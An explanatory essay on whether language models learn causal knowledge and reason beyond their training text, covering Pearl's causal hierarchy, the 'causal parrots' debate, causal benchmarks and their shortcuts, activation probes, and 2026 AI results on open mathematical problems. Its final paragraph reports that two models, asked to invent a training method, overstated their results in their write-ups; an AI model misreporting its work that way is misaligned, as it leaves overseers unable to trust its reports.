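Causal knowledge lets someone predict what an action will do, such as whether taking a pill will cure a headache. A model can work out the climate of France's capital without it. Critics who doubt that language models have causal knowledge can cite a theorem as well as experiments.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he holds that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the upper two levels with aspirin:

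| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches an hour later? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | P(y given do(x)) |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | P(y if x had been different, given what happened) |

The word "do" means that someone sets x, instead of just observing it.

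Chocolate shows why the difference matters. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per head (r = 0.79), probably because wealth increases both. Here is a simplified version with three coin tosses per country. The first decides whether the country is wealthy. If it is, the second decides whether it eats a lot of chocolate, and the third whether it has many laureates. Poor countries have little of either. The shares of countries are then:

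| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Much chocolate | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Little chocolate | 1/8 | 5/8 |

Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, half have many laureates. Among the others, only a sixth do. But if someone gave every country plenty of chocolate, the share with many laureates would stay at a quarter, because neither the first coin nor the third depends on chocolate:

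P(many given much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many given do(much chocolate)) = 1/4

In a second imaginary world, chocolate does produce laureates. A quarter of countries eat a lot of it, and this raises their chance of having many laureates from 1/6 to 1/2. The table for this world is the same as for the first, but here giving every country a lot of chocolate would double the share with many laureates. We can't work out which world we live in from data on chocolate and laureates alone, however much we collect.

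Measuring wealth helps only if we also make assumptions about what causes what. In the first hypothetical world, half of the wealthy countries have many laureates whether or not they eat much chocolate. We would find the same pattern if chocolate made countries wealthy and wealth then produced laureates, but then handing out chocolate would produce more laureates.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem. As *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises it, observational data leave questions about interventions and counterfactuals open for almost all causal models. The missing information can also be large. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes systems of n variables in which a description of fixed length can answer every observational question, but one that answers every question about interventions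 needs on the order of n² bits.

Experiments do not settle every causal question either. Suppose that in a trial, half of the patients given aspirin recover, and so do half of those not given it. Aspirin may do nothing, or it may cure one half of the patients and stop the other half from recovering. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it only in the first case.

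Some critics apply the theorem to language models. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that nearly all current models learn only from observational data and are therefore "provably restricted" to the first level. On this view, any apparent causal reasoning comes from regularities in the training text.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) give a more careful version of the sceptical case, and the best known. They point out what they call a loophole in the theorem. By the theorem, data cannot settle causal questions without causal assumptions, but text contains causal assumptions. One can learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places and making suitable assumptions, or by reading it on Wikipedia. When a model is trained on Wikipedia, its data contains the words "altitude", "lower"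 and "temperature" together, and this correlation between words conveys a causal fact.

Zečević and colleagues call such regularities "correlations of causal facts". They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to lower the training loss. Such a model would be a "causal parrot" that repeats true and false causal claims alike, which could explain why models answer only some causal questions correctly.

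They concede that the conjecture is close to impossible to check directly, because that would require tracing each fact to its source in the training data. They tested the models' answers instead. One set of 15 questions described simple causal chains, some of them about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got 5 right. GPT-4 got 13 right, and all 15 after seeing a few worked examples that included reasoning.

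The questions about invented things count against a literal reading of the conjecture, since no training text describes what Quab causes. But they are weak evidence of causal reasoning. If the prompt states that Quab causes Blaong and that Blaong causes Wahrg, a model only has to link two statements, as it would if "causes" were replaced with "precedes".

Zečević and colleagues also suggest that learning a fact from measurements counts as understanding it, but reading the result does not. This standard seems too strict, because most people who know that mountaintops are cold because of their altitude have never analysed temperature records. Unlike a parrot, they can use the fact, for instance by packing a coat for a mountain they have never visited.

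### Learning from other people's experiments

The direct reply to the theorem is that text contains more than observational data. It also includes reports of what people did and what happened next, from clinical trials to programmers' notes on fixing a bug. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper don't become observational data when someone reads the paper instead of writing it.

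They also argue that a learner can learn a method for finding causes, as a student might from a textbook about past experiments. To test this, they built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An expert program first changed each variable in turn to find out what it affected. The program then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A transformer-based agent learned only by imitating records of the expert.

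In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched correlation-based strategies or simple rules such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value. But it had to intervene during the test, because observing the system was not enough.

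Explanations can provide information that the data lack. In another task, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer occurred together, and agents trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

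Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples of experiments to find which feature of an object mattered. In all four, the answer was one of the same two features. When a third feature mattered in a new case, Chinchilla could identify it, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

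These results refute the claim that passive training can never produce a strategy for finding causes, but they do not show that ordinary text teaches such strategies well. The artificial systems were small, the agent's records came from a nearly perfect expert, and the researchers selected Chinchilla's examples for how well they worked. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to give more robust results.

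### What a capable agent must have learned

Other results start from what an agent can do instead of its training data. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes a decision in an environment and knows how someone has changed that environment. The paper proves that if the agent chooses optimally after every change in a large set, one can reconstruct from its choices the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects its success. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstructed causal model is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall.

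The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a country has many laureates, and it knows that someone has supplied the country with plenty of chocolate. With probability 1 − q, someone has also made sure that the country has many laureates. If p is the probability of many laureates after the chocolate alone, the total probability is:

q × p + (1 − q)

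A good agent switches its prediction from "many" to "few" when this total falls below one half. In the world where wealth is the common cause, p is 1/4 and the agent switches once q exceeds 2/3. In the world where chocolate works, p is 1/2 and the total never falls below one half. We can therefore tell from the switching point which world the agent's choices suit, even though the agent never says anything about causes.

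A second theorem concerns goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can carry out many different sequences of up to n sub-goals. The agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one particular state to another. Then one can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most:

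√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.011 for sequences of 5,001. An agent that can reliably pursue long sequences must therefore have learned the effects of its actions accurately. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect choices by the agent may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

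An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach many goals than to adapt to many changes. It might know exactly how chocolate consumption and wealth will develop after each of its actions without knowing which affects the other at any given moment. It would need to know this to adapt if someone changed one directly.

Neither theorem automatically applies to a model that predicts text. Predicting a word is a decision of the kind the first theorem covers, because the prediction does not alter the text. But the theorem requires the model to predict well after changes to every relevant variable in the world the text describes, and a low average loss on ordinary text does not show that it can. A model could predict articles about chocolate and Nobel prizes very well without encountering a case in which someone hands out chocolate at random. Richens and Everitt also note that an incentive to learn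 a causal model does not help if the training data contain too little information to identify it.

The second theorem fits AI agents better, since they pursue many goals over many steps. But it assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, which an agent working on the internet cannot do. It also shows only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A huge table listing the best action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, much as Block's conversation machine could hold a sensible conversation.

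### Causal benchmarks and their shortcuts

The theorems don't establish what actual models have learned. For several years, the main evidence came from CLadder, a program that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023 to generate yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal structure and gives some probabilities, from which a person could work out the answer with Pearl's methods. Early models did only slightly better than guessing, while recent reasoning models score above 90 percent.

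This progress may have little to do with causal reasoning. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on surface features of the questions, such as their length, certain phrases and which of two probabilities was larger, and it reached 87 percent. In many questions about interventions, the correct answer depends almost entirely on whether the first probability is larger than the second. Comparing the two would give the wrong answer in the chocolate example, where the observed rates are 1/2 and 1/6 but handing out chocolate changes nothing. A question does not test the second level if comparing observed rates is enough to answer it.

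When Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions and the causal structure from the questions, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. With all the probabilities removed, accuracy fell much further but stayed well above chance, even though the answers could no longer be calculated. Some of the remaining accuracy may reflect common sense about familiar causes, but common sense does not explain why deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question cut GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100 percent to about zero.

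The same models scored between 48.6 and 52.2 percent on CounterBench, a similar test of counterfactual questions where guessing gives 50 percent. Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did no better than the much weaker GPT-4o. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and the test's format may have contributed to this result. The CLadder results give little support to either side. High scores could come from shortcuts, but a model that uses a shortcut when one is available might still be able to reason without it.

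Corr2Cause, another early benchmark by Jin and colleagues, asks which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. For example, if A and B don't correlate with each other but each correlates with C, then C cannot be a common cause of both, because that would normally make A and B correlate. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on this test. A fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights reached 92.0, but fine-tuned models did much worse when researchers changed only the variable names.

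Roy and Parbhoo claim to prove that such failures are unavoidable. They argue that when a model represents two candidate answers in almost the same way, the difference between their scores must be small unless the model's weights become very large. But the theorem covers only predictors whose internal features stay almost fixed during training, and it is doubtful that this describes modern language models.

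Their main example also fails. It compares a chain, in which A affects B and B affects C, with a fork, in which B affects both A and C. These structures can produce exactly the same correlations, so a model's failure to tell them apart from correlations alone is not a flaw. The researchers propose asking the model whether C would change if someone set A, and having a separate program combine many such answers. This could work for familiar variables, because text contains causal facts about them, but a model given only correlations can't work out the answer. The researchers' larger benchmark doesn't settle the matter, because the correct answer to all 18,000 of its questions is "no".

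*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similarly worded questions about the same events that have opposite answers. For example, the monsoon season causes both rising umbrella sales and traffic jams, but the rising sales do not cause the jams. The researchers trained models on one question from each pair and tested them on the other, so a model that copied the answer to the most similar training question would be wrong.

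Models trained only on the answers did poorly, while training on intermediate reasoning steps improved accuracy. Adding an irrelevant passage before the steps did more harm to models that wrote out their reasoning than to models gradually trained to answer without writing it out. These results show how easily fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on wording. They show less about what the model knew before fine-tuning, since a causal parrot might also know that umbrellas do not cause traffic jams.

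### A probe that disagrees with the answer

A model's answers can be right or wrong for many reasons, so *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) compared them with the model's activations. Ding and Zhang trained linear probes on questions that agree with common sense, then tested them on 80 CLadder questions that contradict it, for instance by describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the probes found the answer that the prompt supported at least 96.9 percent of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5 percent of the time.

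Ding and Zhang conclude that models can encode the right causal direction without expressing it. Accuracy depended heavily on the form of the question. One model with 7 billion weights was right 26.3 percent of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8 percent of the time when choosing between two opposite arrows. Perhaps the model answered the plain question according to the real world, where smoking does cause cancer. Adding the word "real" to the question lowered the scores further, which fits this explanation.

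Evidence that the models use the encoded causal direction is mixed. Erasing it from one model's activations removed 96 percent of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect reversed. Erasing a random direction had almost no effect. But moving activations along the causal direction did not reliably change the answers. Copying the whole activation from a similar common-sense question corrected 57 percent of the wrong answers, though this may carry over the other question's answer.

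Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the main probe result also has a flaw, because the label the probe learned partly coincides with the format of the question. They ran a more careful test with six kinds of prompt, including some where only the reported results of interventions distinguished a direct cause from other explanations. In a model with 14 billion weights, the probe and the model's own answers were both right every time. When they left the two kinds of prompt with reported interventions out of the probe's training, its accuracy on the direct causes in those prompts fell to 8.3 percent, while the model still answered correctly. In this case, the model's answers were better evidence of what it had worked out than the probe was.

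### When the prompt already contains the cause

When a prompt describes a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer, a probe can read that claim from the model's activations. This shows that the model has taken in a claim that conflicts with most of its training text and has kept track of which thing affects which. This is a useful ability that a model limited to repeating familiar causal facts would lack. But the prompt supplied the causal relation, so the model did not have to discover it, and the result does not show whether the model's weights contain causal knowledge of the real world.

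The probe's success also doesn't show that the model treats the relation as causal. If a prompt said that Anna is taller than Ben, a probe might detect who is taller, but that relation isn't causal. A relation is causal because of what it implies about interventions. A stricter experiment would edit the activation to represent the second chocolate world instead of the first. If the model represents causes, the edit should change its prediction of what happens when someone hands out chocolate, but not its description of how often chocolate and laureates occur together.

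### Events that could not happen

If the prompt doesn't supply knowledge of what is physically possible, that knowledge has to come from the model's weights. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this knowledge with sentences about cooling a drink. Using ice is ordinary, using snow is unlikely, using fire is impossible, and using "yesterday" makes no sense. For each pair of categories, the researchers took matching sentences and averaged the differences between their activations at the final full stop. Each average gave a direction, which they used to classify pairs of sentences from other collections.

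In models with at least 2 billion weights, these directions worked as well as or better than the probability of the sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. They also worked on sentences designed to defeat simple associations, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", which reorders the words of an ordinary sentence. The sentences used to find the directions were about equally rare in all four categories, so how often an event appears in text is unlikely to explain the results. The directions distinguished improbable from impossible events, the hardest distinction, correctly about 85 percent of the time, according to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* (2026).

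The distinctions appeared in a consistent order, both during training and as models grew larger. Models first separated nonsense from everything else, and later separated the impossible from the improbable, a distinction young children also find difficult. When people disagreed about whether an event, such as cleaning a floor with a hat, was impossible or just unlikely, the models' activations along these directions tended to fall between the two categories.

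Lepori describes this, with appropriate caution, as evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The directions found with violations of physical laws also helped identify biological impossibilities, so they are not specific to fire and ice. Preliminary experiments suggest that editing activations along these directions can change what a model writes. But sorting events into possible and impossible does not require predicting the effects of an intervention. Both chocolate worlds contain only possible events, and a model could classify them all correctly without being able to tell the worlds apart.

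## Can models reason beyond their training text?

A model can learn from its training text that ice cools a drink and fire does not. It is harder to explain how a model answers a question when no training text contains the answer. A model that has only stored answers, like Block's conversation machine, should fail, but one that has learned a procedure may succeed. For example, someone who has memorised 12 × 12 = 144 has a stored answer, while someone who can multiply any two numbers on paper has a procedure.

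Most of the procedures a model uses also come from text. A student who multiplies two numbers that no one has multiplied before is still using a schoolbook method. So a model might go beyond its training text only weakly, by using known methods to reach new answers, or more strongly, by finding methods that no text describes.

### Which documents influence an answer

Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, to the pretraining documents that did most to produce them. Retraining a model without each document in turn would cost far too much, so they used an approximation called an influence function. It estimates how the weights would have shifted if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that shift would have changed the probability of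 the answer:

influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

Here g(answer) lists how the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight, and g(document) does the same for the document. H describes how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the weights change. The score is high if learning from the document makes the answer more likely.

The researchers scored 5 million training documents by how much each influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. Each factual question depended on a largely separate set of documents. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of factual questions in the smaller model and 30 percent in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared there. A document that helped with one slope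 question tended to help with the others, and the most influential documents often showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code.

We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure for finding slopes instead of a list of answers. The evidence is limited because the 5 million documents were a small sample of the pretraining text and the scores are approximate. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports the same idea by experiment. Pretraining small transformers on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, which varied with the algorithm. Both studies are about models using familiar methods to reach new answers.

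### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A learned procedure may work only under the conditions that are usual in text. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, 14 + 57 is 71 in ordinary arithmetic but 72 in base nine, where 4 + 7 is written as 12, meaning one nine and two ones. Other tasks changed the starting squares of chess pieces or used a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero. Separate questions checked whether the model had understood the new rule.

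GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance under the altered rules, but consistently worse than under the normal ones, often by a wide margin. Stored answers alone would not explain why the models beat chance, but if they were using a fully general procedure, changing the rules should not have lowered their scores so consistently. People would also make more mistakes in base nine than in base ten, though most could get the sums right with enough time.

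Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made a similar case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested the models on puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually raise. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with few discs, but beyond some number their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

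Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the models' failures came from flaws in the test. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits. Some versions of another puzzle, in which people cross a river by boat, had no solution, yet models were marked as failing when they didn't solve them. When Lawsen asked the models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote correct ones.

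The reply is right about the impossible puzzles and the longest solutions, but it does not explain failures at ten discs, which need only 1,023 moves. Occasional mistakes could explain those, as they could in long state-tracking tasks. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would finish all 1,023 without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. Neither explanation accounts for Apple's finding that a model could solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle requiring 31 moves but failed a river puzzle requiring 11. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, while river puzzles of that size are rare in text, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than length.

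Current models still have trouble with long sequences of simple steps, as Claude Opus 5.5 and three other leading models did in the 2026 test of state tracking. Those failures are poor evidence that the models cannot reason about unfamiliar problems, because by then some of the same companies' models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### The mathematics of 2026

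In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls this the tipping point, but notes that Olympiad problems have known answers. Open problems are a stronger test because no training text contains a solution.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding approximate solutions even slightly better than those from a standard method is as hard as the hardest problems in the large class NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, complained that the paper was horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those that specialists normally use.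 Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published these first reactions in *Shtetl-Optimized* (Aaronson, 2026).

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with internal Claude models. He says he steered the work towards an analogy with an older proof in a related setting, and that Claude then went well beyond what he could do himself. Aaronson announced the news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a title many readers didn't realize was ironic.

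Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean could still accept a proof of the wrong statement, so volunteers compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

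### A new inequality

The published record on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture covers both the earlier attempts and the order in which an AI system found its steps, which makes it easier to see what was new.

The conjecture concerns polynomials that take a string of bits and always give a value between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence, uses this example:

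f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. They conjectured that this influence is at least some fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree (the largest number of bits multiplied together in one term).

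The conjecture matters because a polynomial of this kind gives the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes". An ordinary computer can estimate that probability by reading the most influential bit, then the next, and so on. The conjecture therefore implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings of the data than ordinary computers. Before 2026, the best general bounds on the influence shrank exponentially as d grew. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a bound of (v/d)⁷.

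In 2023, Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed a plan for a proof using fractional certificates. A certificate for an input gives each bit a weight. If any set of bits is flipped, their weights must add up to at least the resulting change in f. Other researchers had shown that polynomials of low degree d have certificates whose weights sum to at most about d². The missing step was to show that certificates with small sums force some bit to be influential. Lovett and Zhang conjectured an inequality that would prove this, but Turturean's paper gives a counterexample to it.

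The AI system kept their general plan and replaced the inequality. For functions whose value is always 0 or 1, the new one is:

largest influence ≥ 4 × average of [1/cost if f = 1, otherwise 0] × average of [1/cost if f = 0, otherwise 0]

Suppose f is 1 only when both of two bits are 1. At the input 11, flipping either bit changes f, so each bit must have weight 1, for a total weight of 2. At 01 and 10, only flipping the 0 changes f, so the total weight is 1. At 00, only flipping both bits changes f, so each bit can have weight 1/2, and the total is also 1. The right side of the inequality is 4 × (1/4 × 1/2) × (3/4 × 1) = 3/8. Each bit's influence is 1/2, so the inequality holds.

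In their exposition *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, four specialists (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) write that, as far as they know, even a simpler case of this inequality was new. They also connect each main step to earlier work. During the run, instances of a non-public Anthropic model found several older results in the literature and set out to prove a version of them for fractional certificates. The instances proposed the new inequality before any of the other main steps, but proved it only after finding two further results that lead to it. The system had a complete proof on the third day, then improved the exponent from 22 to 11 and finally to 7.

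The model chose a useful statement to prove in place of a false one and found a way to prove it, which takes more than retrieving a proof or applying a known recipe. The ingredients came largely from earlier papers, as they do in most human mathematics. Lean accepted the proof, and specialists went through it and understood it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gave these as his two reasons for believing the proof before he had worked through it himself. A later paper, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), reached the result by a different route, using an inequality from 2005.

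### Were these just the easy problems?

AI's famous successes could mislead if it suited only a few problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

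Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the idea that AI was good only at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching many cases.

The failures are less visible than the successes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of roughly 9 percent. That rate is very high for open problems, but the model made no reported progress on most of them. Selective reporting is less of a concern with the Riemann hypothesis. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously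 advanced AI.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning?

The models behind these results had extensive post-training, so their success does not show what next-token prediction achieves by itself. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use the ones it already has.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. They gave each model many attempts and measured how often at least one was correct. If p is the chance of success on a single attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

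pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but causes it to abandon the only approach that worked on problem B:

| Chance of success (invented figures) | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Trained model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Base model, 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Trained model, 256 attempts | nearly 100% | 0% | 50% |

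Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, the trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 percent higher at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning were all already present in the base models, and that training had made some of them more likely and others less likely.

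One objection is that the test rewards lucky guesses. Answers in one widely used mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have about a 64 percent chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions and found valid reasoning in them, so guessing cannot explain all their correct answers. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues counted an attempt only if a language model judged its reasoning correct as well as its answer. On two recent editions of the same contest, a trained model then stayed ahead of its base model at every k.

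Other replies changed the training. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and the model solved some puzzles that its base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The method raised the scores of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models at both 1 and 256 attempts. However, the teacher supplied some of the new reasoning, so the result is stronger evidence that post-training can extend a model's abilities than that rewards alone can do so.

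Much also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so any base model could in principle write any proof. If a proof has 10,000 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99, the chance of writing the whole proof is about 10⁻⁴⁴. At 0.9999 per token, it is 37 percent. The true chances are higher, because many different texts would express the same proof. Training that raised the probability per token from 0.99 to 0.9999 would only strengthen tendencies the base model already had, yet the model would go from almost never writing the proof to writing it about one time in three. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities on short contest problems, but for proofs that take thousands of dependent steps, the difference between drawing out an ability and adding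 one may matter little in practice.

### What each ingredient contributes

Models learn most of what they need for reasoning from next-token prediction. The study by Ruis and colleagues suggests that this training teaches procedures as well as facts. The base models' success over many attempts suggests that they can already combine these procedures into correct solutions. Reinforcement learning makes the successful combinations much more frequent, and long written reasoning lets a model chain together more steps than fit in one forward pass.

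Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each right half the time. If it can check only the finished proof, it needs about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average, but if it can check each step before going on, it needs only about 20 attempts at individual steps. Lean can provide such checks in mathematics. In the Aaronson–Ambainis run, several instances of the model also proposed ideas, tested them and supervised one another. Aaronson does not know how much this arrangement contributed compared with the model itself. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's model mostly received a single prompt for each problem, so such an arrangement is not always necessary.

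Progress may be slower where checking results is expensive and less conclusive, as in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the human method, so their scores are not evidence that they could have invented it.
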